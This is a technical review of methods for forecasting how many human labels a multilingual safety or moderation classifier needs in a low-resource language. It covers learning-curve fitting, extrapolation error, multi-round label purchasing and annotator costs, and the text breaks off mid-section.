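# Forecasting how many labels a safety classifier needs in a new language

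## What is being forecast

An oversight classifier is a model that labels posts, prompts or AI outputs so that a platform can block the harmful ones, flag them, or send them to a person. *CREST* (2025) describes one built from XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in about a hundred languages, with one extra layer on top that outputs either "safe" or "unsafe". Such a classifier learns to recognize harm from examples that people have labelled, most of which are in English. A team that wants to deploy it in another language, the target language, can pay native speakers to label new examples. The team usually has to decide how many labels to order before it knows how much they will help, so its decision relies on a forecast, even if only an informal one.

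The need is greatest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few labelled datasets. The term has little to do with the number of speakers. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) counts Tamil as low-resource, though about 80 million people speak it.

Reusing the English classifier in a new language can leave harmful text up. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, point out that multilingual models learn smaller languages largely through their connections to English, and carry English associations over. Their example is the Basque word *uso*, which means "dove", a bird that suggests peace in English, but is often used as a homophobic insult. A classifier that has carried over the English association will miss the insult.

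Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open safety model reported to cover 119 languages, on about 140 hateful statements per language without slurs or profanity. The model missed 8.6% of them in English, 9.3% in Spanish, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. The model's developers also built it to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, but that mismatch was the same in every language, so the gap between languages is better evidence than any single figure. The miss rate in Spanish was close to that in English, which is a reason not to use one label count for all languages.

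### The problem, stated exactly

The clearest statement of the forecasting problem comes from computer vision. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, had image recognition in mind, though nothing in the statement depends on images. A team has a pilot set of n₀ labelled examples, a model, a target score v that the model does not yet reach, and a way of choosing further examples. Write V(n) for the model's score after training on n labels. The task is to find the smallest number of additional labels, n, for which

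V(n₀ + n) ≥ v

and to get there within a fixed number of rounds of collection, because starting each round is itself slow and expensive.

The number of labels needed changes if any of those factors changes. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, with 50 to 5,000 labels each. The score jumped after 50 labels on some tasks but barely moved on others until the model had many more. The model's score before any training did not reliably distinguish these two kinds of task, so a team cannot infer how many labels it needs from the English classifier's first result in the target language.

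The statement above assumes that the pilot set and the later labels come from the same source. If they are gathered differently, the pilot set is a poor guide to the later labels. Teams that label harmful text often break this assumption, because harmful posts are scarce and random sampling finds few of them. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) built datasets of hateful, abusive and neutral tweets in 15 African languages. They searched mainly by keyword, and in several languages they also had annotators pick out likely offenders before the main labelling began.

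There is also the question of what to do with an uncertain answer. In a follow-up, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, treat the required number of labels as a random quantity and put prices on both kinds of mistake. Let c be the cost of one label, P the penalty for missing the target, and F(m) the probability that m labels are enough. With one round of collection, the team should choose n to minimise

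c·n + P·(1 − F(n₀ + n)).

The rule is to keep buying labels until the next one costs more than the penalty for missing the target multiplied by the chance that this label is the one that lets the model reach it. For example, a startup that pays $1 per image and loses $1,000,000 if its detector falls short should stop when that chance drops below one in a million. The paper also extends the method to data sources with different prices, such as rare categories whose examples cost more to find. A planner therefore needs a spread of plausible label counts, because a single best guess doesn't show how many extra labels to buy in case it is too low.

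### What the budget pays for

A label is one person's judgement of which category an example belongs to, and the annotation budget is all the labels a team pays for. The team uses some labels to train the classifier and others to test it. The test labels belong to the held-out test set, which contains examples from the same source that the team keeps out of training so that it can score the classifier on unseen text. The rest are repeat labels, which the team collects from several people for the same example to check whether they agree.

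The Somali part of AfriHate holds 4,660 tweets, of which 3,174 were used for training, 741 for tuning and 745 for testing. Four people labelled each tweet, giving roughly 18,600 judgements in total, or nearly six for every training tweet. Published learning curves normally count each example once, however many people judged it, so a forecast of "3,000 labels" read from such a curve may mean collecting several times that many judgements.

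Repeats are worth the labelling effort because without them a team cannot tell whether a disappointing score reflects too few labels or labels that contradict one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Muhammad and colleagues found agreement of 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya and 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. Some disagreement comes from regional differences in meaning. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so two careful native speakers may label the same tweet differently.

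The test set also adds substantially to the number of labels needed. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, with a typical error rate of 10%, a team needs about 200 test cases per language to show that one language does ten points worse than the others. Each category or type of error that the team wants to compare needs its own 200.

### Who bears the cost

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, describe annotation as the most resource-intensive part of building language technology for African languages. The work falls to native speakers with little time to spare, and it has to be repeated for every new language and task. The workload seems modest for news articles, since Vangala and colleagues estimate that one annotator can label about 500 headlines and opening passages in a working day.

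Labelling harmful text is slower, or should be. *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, limited its annotators to 50 items a day to protect them. At that rate, one person would need ten working days to produce 500 labels and about 370 to produce the Somali judgements above. A team can finish sooner by hiring more people, and *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends spreading the hardest material across a team as well as limiting daily exposure. But annotators for these languages are hard to find. Muhammad and colleagues could not recruit them on the usual crowdsourcing platforms, and trained between three and eleven native speakers per language.

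They paid those annotators more than the minimum wage and let them quit at any time. Conditions elsewhere are often worse. *Queering the Audits* (2026) cites press reports of Kenyan annotators who earned less than $2 an hour with inadequate psychological support, and Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found Kenyan workers still underpaid for this labour. Elswah and colleagues describe local researchers who enlist students and friends, while developers interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025) said they often relied on undergraduates and could offer them no mental health support. A forecast that is 2,000 labels too high wastes money and also puts people through 2,000 unnecessary readings of material that may well distress them.

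If the forecast for a moderation classifier is too low, most of the damage falls on speakers of the target language, whose harmless posts are removed or whose abusers go unnoticed. That damage may never appear in the accounts of whoever set the budget, whereas in the startup example the company that misses its target also bears the penalty. Nicholas and Bhatia describe a related funding problem, in which every company would benefit from better data in these languages but none expects to recoup what it spends. Both problems push budgets down, whatever the forecast.

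### Curves and scores

A learning curve is a classifier's score plotted against the number of labels it was trained on. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the formal version in terms of error, so that their curves fall where a score would rise. Let Sₙ be a random training set of n examples, A(Sₙ) the classifier that a learning method A produces from it, and R its expected error on new examples from the same source. The learning curve is the average

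R̄ₙ(A) = E[R(A(Sₙ))]

taken over all the training sets of size n that one might have drawn. The averaging matters in practice, because one batch of 50 labels can be luckier than another. Researchers approximate the average by training on several random subsets of each size and scoring every resulting classifier on held-out examples.

Extrapolation means predicting the score for larger sets of labels than any yet tried, usually by fitting a formula to the measured part of the curve. The ceiling is the score that the fitted curve approaches as the number of labels grows without limit. A plateau is a stretch where more labels bring little or no gain. It may be far from the ceiling, because some curves flatten and then climb again. Other curves get worse with more data. Viering and Loog collect enough such cases to conclude that no single formula fits all learning curves.

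The score itself needs as much care as the curve. Suppose a classifier has sorted 1,000 posts, 50 of them truly harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of real traffic that belongs to a category. If these posts are a fair sample of the traffic, the prevalence of harm is 5%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 30 of 60, or 50%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flagged, here 30 of 50, or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.55 for the harmful category. The same formula gives 0.97 for the harmless category. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, here 0.76.

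Accuracy, the share of all posts sorted correctly, is 95%. A classifier that flagged nothing would also score 95%, so accuracy is close to useless for rare harms. Macro-F1 would drop to 0.49 for such a classifier. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several safety models keep their precision high by flagging too little in languages other than English, so their accuracy looks good while their recall falls sharply.

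Unlike recall, precision also depends on prevalence. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same classifier's precision rises from 50% to about 95%, although it still flags the same share of harmful posts and the same share of harmless ones. Datasets enriched by keyword search contain far more harm than ordinary traffic does, so precision measured on them will usually be higher than precision on ordinary traffic.

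### Three targets with different budgets

The number of labels a classifier needs depends on the target it must meet. The literature uses quite different kinds of targets, and a classifier can meet one while failing another badly.

One possible target is **a share of the model's own best score**. Vangala and colleagues report the number of labels at which a classifier reaches 95% of the macro-F1 it gets from the full training set. Beyond that point extra labels add little, but a classifier can reach it and still be poor. For the sentiment of tweets in Xitsonga, their fitted curve reaches the 95% mark at about 700 labels, but the full-data score is only 0.49, so a classifier trained on that many labels scores about 0.47. Percentages from different studies are also not always comparable. Je and Raffel set zero at the model's score before training and one at human level, or at the best score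 observed if that is higher. If a model starts at 0.60 and the best score is 0.80, then 0.70 is halfway on their scale but 88% of the best score.

**A fixed score**, such as a macro-F1 of 0.75, comes from a contract, a policy or the performance of the system the model replaces. This is the target in the formal statement above. Unlike a share of the model's own best score, a fixed score may lie above the model's ceiling. In that case, the useful forecast is that no number of labels will reach the target with that model.

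Safety often requires **a guaranteed recall on one harmful category**, such as catching 90% of threats. The target also needs a limit on false flags, since a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. To guarantee the recall, the test set must contain enough harmful examples to rule out a much lower true figure. At 5% prevalence, random sampling yields about one harmful post for every 20 labels, so both training and testing require many labels.

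The classifier in the invented table passes a fixed macro-F1 target of 0.75, and if its best possible macro-F1 is 0.78, it has reached 97% of that. Yet it misses 40% of the harm. Real data in Yorùbá showed a similar problem. One of the AfriHate classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 0.57 after training on 3,336 tweets, but its F1 was 0.84 for abusive tweets, 0.81 for neutral ones and 0.07 for hateful ones. The Yorùbá data contained only 150 hateful tweets, and at least 100 of those went to the test set, which left at most 50 for everything else. The total number of labels was respectable, but it was a poor guide to performance on hateful tweets, the category that mattered most.

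Researchers can check a forecast only once they have the labels, so the evidence comes from datasets that are already labelled. With large image and tabular datasets, they can hide most of the labels, make a forecast and compare it with the actual result. This measures how wrong forecasts get, but on data quite unlike hateful posts. Experiments in low-resource languages trace real learning curves, mostly for news topics and sentiment. Finished moderation datasets contain the right kind of text, but they usually show how well a classifier performs at only one number of labels, not how performance changes as labels are added.

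## From a fitted curve to a label count

To predict a label count, a team usually trains classifiers on small portions of its pilot set, fits a curve to their scores, and finds the number of labels at which the curve reaches the target. Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues described this method for planning annotation in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance* (2012). They worked with clinical notes and observed that researchers in that field often chose how much to label based on their budget. Cortes and colleagues had extrapolated learning curves in 1994 to decide which neural networks were worth training in full, and Mukherjee and colleagues had applied the idea to gene-expression data in 2003. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) still cites Figueroa and colleagues for the method, but warns that its accuracy varies.

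### Training, fitting and solving

The team first sets aside a test set and chooses several training sizes. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (Harvey, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 60, 94, 147, 230 and 360 medical images, each size about 1.6 times the one before. The training sets are nested, so each larger set includes all the images in the smaller ones. The team trains a new classifier on each set and scores every classifier on the same test set.

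Figueroa and colleagues repeated the exercise 100 times and averaged the scores at each size to reduce the effect of lucky draws. They needed at least five sizes for a useful fit. Viering and Loog also recommend retuning settings such as the learning rate at each size, because the best settings depend on the number of examples. A classifier with settings chosen for 360 examples may do worse than it could on 60, which makes the curve too steep.

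The usual formula for the curve is the inverse power law:

F(n) = a − b·n^(−c)

Here F(n) is the score after training on n labels and a is the ceiling. The gap below the ceiling is b·n^(−c), so b sets the size of the gap and c sets how fast it closes. With c = 0.5, halving the gap takes four times as many labels. A fitting program finds the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the measured scores.

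To find the label count for a target V, set F(n) equal to V. Then b·n^(−c) = a − V, and

n = (b / (a − V))^(1/c).

This n includes the training labels the team already has. If V is at or above a, the equation has no solution, because the model cannot reach the target.

Figueroa and colleagues tested the method on sentences about smoking from hospital discharge summaries and on a standard dataset of waveforms. Across 568 fits, the average forecast error fell below one percentage point of accuracy after 80 to 560 labels, depending on the dataset and how they chose the examples. A real pilot of 80 labels would probably do worse. The researchers drew their samples from pools of thousands of labelled examples and tested on at least 1,000 more, whereas a team with only 80 labels can reshuffle them but cannot draw 100 different sets of 80. The team's curve would probably be rougher, and the researchers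 expected rougher curves to give less accurate fits.

### Choosing the formula

Several other formulas compete with the inverse power law, and all but one of those below have a ceiling.

| Form | Score after n labels | Ceiling | Labels needed for target V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse power law | a − b·n^(−c) | a | (b/(a − V))^(1/c) |
| Logarithmic | a + b·ln n | none | e^((V − a)/b) |
| Exponential | a − b·e^(−cn) | a | (1/c)·ln(b/(a − V)) |
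| Four-parameter power law | a − b·(n + d)^(−c) | a | (b/(a − V))^(1/c) − d |
| Four-parameter exponential | a − b·e^(−c·n^d) | a | ((1/c)·ln(b/(a − V)))^(1/d) |

The choice of curve can affect the label count more than the data does. In an invented example, a pilot gives an accuracy of 0.640 with 25 labels, 0.687 with 50 and 0.720 with 100, and the target is 0.76. An inverse power law with a ceiling of 0.80 passes through all three points and gives 400 labels. An exponential curve also fits all three exactly, but its ceiling is 0.73, so on that curve no number of labels reaches the target. The best-fitting logarithm comes within 0.005 of each point and gives about 190 labels.

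That logarithm also passes 100% accuracy at about 12,300 labels. Viering and Loog object to such formulas in general, because most scores have an upper limit and a formula that rises forever must eventually be badly wrong. It may still do well over a short range. But it gives a label count for any target, including impossible ones, so a team that relies on it won't find out when its model cannot reach the target.

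Orth and Bloodgood (2020), in *Early Forecasting of Text Classification Accuracy and F-Measure with Active Learning*, compared five formulas on English newsgroup posts, spam, film reviews and other texts, and found that the logarithm gave the best forecasts. They did not test the inverse power law with an adjustable ceiling, which, according to Viering and Loog, has often extrapolated best in studies that included it. The clearest evidence for the exponential comes from Brumen and colleagues, who fitted curves to 121 datasets. The exponential fitted 64 of them most closely and the power law 13, but closeness was measured only on the points used for fitting, which is weak evidence about forecasts.

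A fourth parameter lets a curve follow the measured scores more closely, but with five training sizes, the fit then has only one more data point than parameters. When Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) added a fourth parameter for image classifiers in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, the average error in predicting the score at a size left out of the fit rose from 1.04 to 1.30 percentage points. In *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023) combined three formulas, one with four parameters, to forecast accuracy on English reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries. Their forecasts were within about 0.9 points using 10% of the training data, but that was about 1,700 labels for the smallest dataset and 39,000 for the largest, far more than most pilots in a low-resource language will have.

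Theory also gives a reason to prefer a power law for harmful text. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) models a learner that masters each situation the first time it occurs. If there are K equally common situations, the share not yet mastered after n examples is about e^(−n/K), which is an exponential curve. If a few situations are common and most are rare, with the k-th most common occurring in proportion to k^(−(1+β)), the share falls as n^(−β/(1+β)), which is a power law. Setting β = 1 gives c = 0.5. With β = 0.5, rare situations make up more of the total, c drops to one third, and halving the gap takes eight times as many labels. Abusive language probably resembles the uneven case, with a few common insults and many local or newly coined ones. The model is crude, though, because it leaves out generalization, and a classifier that has learned one insult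 may recognize a related one.

### Why small score errors become large label errors

Near its ceiling a learning curve is almost flat, so a slight change in its height moves the point where it crosses the target a long way. The slope of the inverse power law is b·c·n^(−c−1). At the target, b·n^(−c) equals a − V, so the slope there is c(a − V)/n. An error of ε in the score moves the crossing point by ε divided by that slope. As a share of n, the error in the label count is therefore roughly

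ε / (c·(a − V)).

Take the invented curve above, with b = 0.8, c = 0.5 and V = 0.76, and change only the ceiling:

| Ceiling a | Gap a − V | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.05 | 256 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 400 |
| 0.79 | 0.03 | 711 |
| 0.77 | 0.01 | 6,400 |

Starting from a ceiling of 0.80, the rule predicts that an error of one percentage point in that ceiling changes the label count by 0.01 ÷ (0.5 × 0.04), or 50%. The actual change is a 36% decrease or a 78% increase, depending on the direction of the error, because the rule is exact only for very small errors. The gap between the increase and the decrease widens as the target approaches the ceiling, which strengthens the case for ordering more labels than the central estimate.

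An unrepresentative test set shifts the whole curve up or down, just as changing *a* alone does. If a classifier is right 76% of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 test posts has a standard error of about three points. Repeating the training draws does not remove this error, because every classifier is tested on the same 200 posts. If those posts are three points too easy, a true ceiling of 0.77 will look like 0.80, and the team will plan for 400 labels when it needs 6,400. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,800 test labels, several times the training set the team is trying to plan.

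Extrapolation adds its own error, because quite different values of a, b and c can produce nearly the same curve over the pilot sizes. Hoiem and colleagues refitted the curve for one image classifier 100 times, using resampled scores. The classifier's estimated error at the largest size used for fitting was stable, but the predicted ceiling varied widely.

How much this matters depends on the target. In the invented example, curves with ceilings of 0.79 and 0.81 can both fit the pilot results of 0.64 at 25 labels and 0.72 at 100, if b and c change to compensate. For a target of 0.76, they give 467 and 360 labels, a range a team could plan around. For a target of 0.78, they give about 3,400 and 1,100, a range so wide that the forecast is nearly worthless.

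*How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) found similar sensitivity in medical images. For brain scans chosen at random, the fitted curve gave 1,800 labels for 95% accuracy, but moving the target from 90% to 99.5% changed the estimate by 7,107 labels. The paper sets no target closer than half a point to the fitted ceiling, because in that range a tiny error in the ceiling can make the label count arbitrarily large.

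They also rule out any method of choosing examples whose fitted ceiling is below the target. This is sensible if the ceiling is right, but a forecast that a target is unreachable needs as much caution as a forecast of the label count. For one method of choosing skin-lesion images, the fitted ceiling was 54.7%, but the classifier reached 68.7% when trained on all the labels.

### Weights and intervals

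Many researchers give scores at small sizes less weight, because these scores vary more from one draw to the next and are furthest from the sizes the team wants to know about. The program multiplies each squared difference by a weight before adding them up. Figueroa and colleagues used weights that rise in equal steps, so with five sizes the smallest counts for 0.2 and the largest for 1. This cut the average forecast error from 2.01 to 1.15 percentage points in telling smokers from non-smokers with random sampling, but made no difference on the waveforms. Hoiem and colleagues instead estimated how noisy the scores were at each size and gave noisier ones less weight, which reduced their average error from 1.21 to 1.04 points. Chang and colleagues found that on film reviews, weighting nearly halved the error of the inverse power law but did not change that of a four-parameter form. Weighting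 requires no extra labels and seems to do little harm, so a team might as well use it.

An interval is harder to get right. The standard calculation measures how quickly the fit worsens as a, b and c move away from their best values, and converts that into a range of plausible scores at each size. Figueroa and colleagues warn that their own 95% intervals may be too narrow. Viering and Loog advise caution with such intervals, partly because the calculation usually assumes a kind of noise that would allow impossible scores. The calculation also assumes that the formula is correct, so in the invented example, an interval around the inverse power law would not show that an exponential fits the same points equally well.

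Bayesian extrapolation starts from a spread of curves that seem plausible before the pilot, and gives more weight to those that agree with the pilot scores. Harvey and colleagues centred their spread on an inverse power law and let it widen with distance from the pilot sizes. They placed the ceiling somewhere between the best pilot score and the highest score that experts thought possible. They used at most 360 images to forecast the score at 20,000.

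In six of seven tasks, the 95% intervals contained the real score essentially every time, so they were wider than necessary. In the seventh, detecting effusion on chest X-rays, they contained it only 49% of the time. Without the prior assumptions, coverage on the three chest X-ray tasks fell to 55%, 15% and zero. The assumptions therefore helped, but even with them, the actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval could be far below 95%.

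These intervals are for scores, so the team has to convert them into label counts. The low estimate is the number of labels at which the upper edge of the band reaches the target score, and the high estimate is the number at which the lower edge reaches it. Often the lower edge levels off below the target. The forecast then has no upper limit, and the team can give only a minimum, such as 300 labels.

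### What has to stay the same

A fitted curve applies to new labels only if the conditions of the pilot stay the same. Chang and colleagues assume that the model and its settings don't change, and note that their results could differ if a team chose its examples differently or label quality varied. The formulas with a ceiling also work only if the curve keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts. Viering and Loog's review gives examples of each of these conditions failing.

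The model has to stay fixed because learning curves can cross. In a comparison on 36 datasets, the curves for logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15. Logistic regression, the simpler method, was better with few examples, and the more flexible decision trees were better with many. A team that runs its pilot on a small model and deploys a larger one therefore needs a new curve, and the model that performs best in the pilot may not be the best one to deploy.

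The source of examples has to stay fixed too. Active learning breaks this condition because software selects the examples expected to teach the classifier most. Viering and Loog report that the resulting curves often peak and then fall as the rest of the pool is added, and Orth and Bloodgood found these curves harder to forecast than those from random sampling.

A change in labelling policy can alter both the ceiling and the shape of the curve. Two theoretical results in the review illustrate this for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. If two equally common categories are far enough apart, the expected error halves with every additional label. If they overlap, so that identical examples can carry different labels, the error in one worked case falls as a slow power law and levels off at a third. A policy that leaves borderline posts to each annotator's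 judgement makes the categories overlap more. If the team tightens the policy halfway through, the pilot curve no longer describes the team's task.

Even when nothing changes, the curve may not keep rising with diminishing gains. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found significant departures from that pattern in about 14% of curves for tabular data. One such departure is a sudden improvement. Viering and Loog constructed an example with 100 measurements, of which 99 were noise and one weakly indicated the category. The classifier's error dropped abruptly at 100 training examples, so a pilot of 80 would have missed the improvement. A flat early curve can mean either that the model has learned all it can or that it is about to improve sharply, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*.

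A curve can also rise and then fall permanently. Viering and Loog trace this to cases where the model is too simple for the problem and training optimizes something other than the score of interest. This mismatch can occur with F1, which is hard to optimize directly, so training usually minimizes some other measure of error. F1 is also harder to forecast than accuracy. When Orth and Bloodgood fitted logarithms to the first 15% of the training data, their forecasts were off by an average of 0.021 for accuracy and 0.129 for F1. On the invented curve above, an error of 0.01 already changes the label count by about half, so an error of 0.129 would make the count unusable.

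## Tests of extrapolation where the full curve is known

To test a forecast, researchers treat a small part of a fully labelled dataset as the pilot set and fit a curve to the pilot scores. Then they train on larger portions of the dataset and compare the real scores with the forecast.

These tests can measure error in the score and error in the label count. Suppose a curve predicts 80% accuracy at 5,000 labels, but the classifier reaches only 77% there and needs 8,000 labels to reach 80%. The score error is 3 percentage points, and the label-count error is 3,000 labels. A budget depends on the label count, but many studies report only the score error.

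### Forecasts for images

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood and colleagues measured both errors on seven vision tasks, such as classifying photographs and finding vehicles in driving scenes. In most tests, the pilot held 10% of the dataset. They trained a model on several portions of the pilot and fitted four formulas to the scores. To get the real curve, they trained on larger portions, up to the full dataset, and joined the scores with straight lines.

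The clearest example comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The classifier needed about 900,000 of them to reach 67% accuracy. With a pilot of 600,000, the four formulas predicted the accuracy at 900,000 with errors of 1 to 6 percentage points. Their estimates of how many labels the classifier needed to reach 67% were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The worst was 34% too low, a large error given that the target was only 1.5 times the size of the pilot.

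With a pilot of 125,000 images, the predicted scores were much worse. The typical error was 24 points for a power law, 17 for a logarithm and 60 for a formula called the algebraic root. An arctan curve had an error of only 3 points, but it predicted that reaching 67% would take about 4.5 million images, five times the real requirement and more than three times as many as ImageNet contains.

The shape of the arctan curve helps to explain how this can happen. Its formula is

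F(n) = (200/π)·arctan(θ₁·(π/2)·n + θ₂) + θ₃,

where the fitting program chooses the three θ values. When n is large, this is close to a − b/n, the inverse power law with c fixed at 1. Such a curve flattens quickly, and in most of the tests it ran below the real scores. Being a few points low hardly affects the average error, but where the curve is almost flat it can multiply the label count.

The power law and the logarithm tended to err in the other direction. Mahmood and colleagues used a version of the power law whose exponent can be positive, so the curve can rise without limit. In one test with a larger network and a pilot of 5,000 photographs, its typical error was 276 points on a 100-point scale. Curves that rise too fast underestimate how many labels are needed. That mistake matters less if the team can order more later.

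### Buying labels in several rounds

To measure how much further rounds of labeling help, Mahmood and colleagues simulated a team that uses its curve to estimate how many labels it needs, buys them, retrains, and refits the curve with the new score included. The team stops when it reaches the target or runs out of rounds. They divided the total number of labels, including the pilot, by the smallest total that would have reached the target. A ratio below 1 means the team fell short.

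The table gives the lowest ratio across all the targets tested, using the power law. The last two columns include a correction explained below.

| Task | One round | Five rounds | One round, corrected | Five rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 categories (CIFAR100) | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Finding objects in photographs (VOC) | 1.08 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.03 |
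| Outlining objects in driving scenes (BDD100K) | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| Overhead maps from driving scenes (nuScenes) | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |

On ImageNet, a single round collected as little as 43% of the images needed. Five rounds raised this to 85%, because each round added a point to the curve closer to the target. Even with five rounds, the team missed at least one target on four of these five tasks.

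The correction factor, τ, is a fixed number of points added to the target score. To reach a score of V, the team solves for the number of labels that would give V + τ. Mahmood and colleagues chose τ by running the simulation on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, and raising τ until the team reached every target. They then used the same τ on the other datasets. With this correction and five rounds, the team reached every target using the three formulas that had tended to underestimate the labels needed, and collected about 1 to 2.5 times the minimum number of labels.

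With only one round, the same method could greatly overestimate the data needed. For the overhead maps, it raised the forecast from 58% of the required images to more than 24 times the requirement. A moderation team would face a similar risk if it learned τ from an English or Hindi hate-speech dataset and applied it to Somali. Nobody appears to have tested whether a correction learned in one language works in another. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* cites some support for the general idea of borrowing, a 2024 study by Dayimu and colleagues in which adding similar outside data to a medical pilot improved the extrapolation.

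More rounds help only when the early purchases are too small, because a team can't return labels it has already bought. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem with much smaller pilots, usually five images per category. On three of its 16 image classification datasets, a power law overestimated the number of images needed by a factor of more than 1,000. Allowing five rounds made no difference on those three, because the first purchase was already too large.

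The first of two remedies was a formula whose curve bends at small dataset sizes and straightens later, with the changeover point learned from other datasets. It reduced the average error in the score from 9.2 to 5.8 points. But on photographs of diseased cassava leaves, its estimate was about 90 times the number of images needed, while the power law's was less than three times that number.

Their other remedy was to cap each order at the number of images the curve could cover with reasonable confidence, meaning that three standard deviations of the predicted score stayed within five points. With the new formula and the cap, the total fell to about 1.5 times the requirement for cassava, and from about 16 times to 1.2 times for photographs of car models. The cap is probably the most useful idea here for a team with a small pilot, because it limits the damage from a bad curve even if nobody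 knows the curve is bad.

These simulations don't account for the need to keep trained native speakers available between rounds, while a team labelling hate speech retrains its classifier and decides how many labels to order next. They also assume that nothing else changes, but Mahmood and colleagues note that real teams may change the model between rounds or start looking for examples of whichever category the classifier handles badly.

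Forecasts for single categories were tested on nine kinds of object in driving scenes. Most of the fitted curves were too optimistic. With five rounds of collection and the correction, the three optimistic formulas generally led to collecting one to three times the minimum data needed. They did worst on bicycles and construction vehicles, whose real curves were noisy and sometimes fell slightly as data was added. A team that needs high recall on threats is also forecasting a single category, so the figures for whole datasets are probably too favourable for its case.

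### Bounds from several curves

A team that can order labels only once can still use the disagreement between formulas to estimate a range for how many it needs. Mahmood and colleagues fitted eight formulas to the same pilot and used the lowest and highest predicted label counts as bounds. For image classification, the true requirement fell within these bounds more than 80% of the time. For 3D object detection, bounds from a 10% pilot contained the true requirement 88% of the time.

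Those bounds were extremely wide, averaging 0.56 times the true total at the lower end and 31 times at the upper end. For a classifier that needed 2,000 labels, the range would be about 1,100 to 62,000. Starting with half the dataset barely helped. The upper bound was still 27 times the true total, and the range included the true total slightly less often.

The lower bound may be more useful than the upper one. If every formula gives an estimate of at least 3,000 labels for a target and the budget covers 1,000, the team has good reason to change the target or the model. The range shows how much the formulas' estimates differ and is not a confidence interval. The four main formulas all assume that the curve keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts, so all four can be wrong if the real curve falls or jumps.

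### Forecasts for English text

Chang and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer language model. They fitted curves to its accuracy with 1% to 10% of the training data, then checked the curves at sizes from 55% to 100%. For English text, the forecasts were within about 0.9 points. The table converts their pilots with 10% of the data into annotation time.

| Dataset | Full training set | 10% pilot | Working days for one person at 50 labels a day |
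|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 17,000 | 1,700 | 34 |
| Film review sentences (SST2) | 47,000 | 4,700 | 94 |
| News topics (AG News) | 84,000 | 8,400 | 168 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 392,000 | 39,200 | 784 |

The last column assumes one judgement per example and the daily limit that protected the annotators of toxic memes. With four judgements per example, as in the Somali hate-speech data, even the smallest pilot, of 1,700 labels, would take 136 working days. A low-resource project could perhaps manage that, but it is a lot of work for a pilot. The whole Somali training set has only 3,174 tweets, so the pilot would label the equivalent of more than half of it.

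The team could instead take 10% of its own planned dataset, which for the Somali data would be about 317 tweets. Chang and colleagues provide no evidence that this would work. Their smallest training portion held about 170 reviews, whereas 1% of the Somali data is 32 tweets. Their test sets were also large, with 25,000 reviews for IMDB. On the 745 Somali test tweets, a measured accuracy of 76% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the forecasting error Chang and colleagues reported.

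They tested only scores, so the error in the label count is unknown. The rule derived earlier implies that an error of 0.9 points would change the label count by about 45% if c = 0.5 and the target is four points below the ceiling.

They were less successful at finding a stopping point than at forecasting scores. They looked for the size at which the fitted curve's further gains became negligible, and compared the predicted accuracy there with the actual accuracy with the full training set. The two differed by 2.4 to 5.6 points. The gap was largest on SST2, where the predicted stopping point was about 9,000 of the 47,000 labels. A team that stopped there would have saved a lot of money but misjudged what more labels could achieve.

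### Curves that fall or jump

All of these forecasts depend on the curve having a regular shape. Yan and colleagues tested that assumption on a much larger scale in LCDB 1.1, a database of learning curves for tabular data. In their main analysis, which used 72 datasets, they trained each type of classifier 25 times at every training-set size, on different splits of the data, and tested whether any fall or bulge in the curve was too large to be chance.

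About 14% of the curves were irregular, but the same tests found only 8% in an older version of the database with a quarter as many training sizes. A pilot with five training sizes would miss even more of the irregular curves.

Yan and colleagues describe three patterns:

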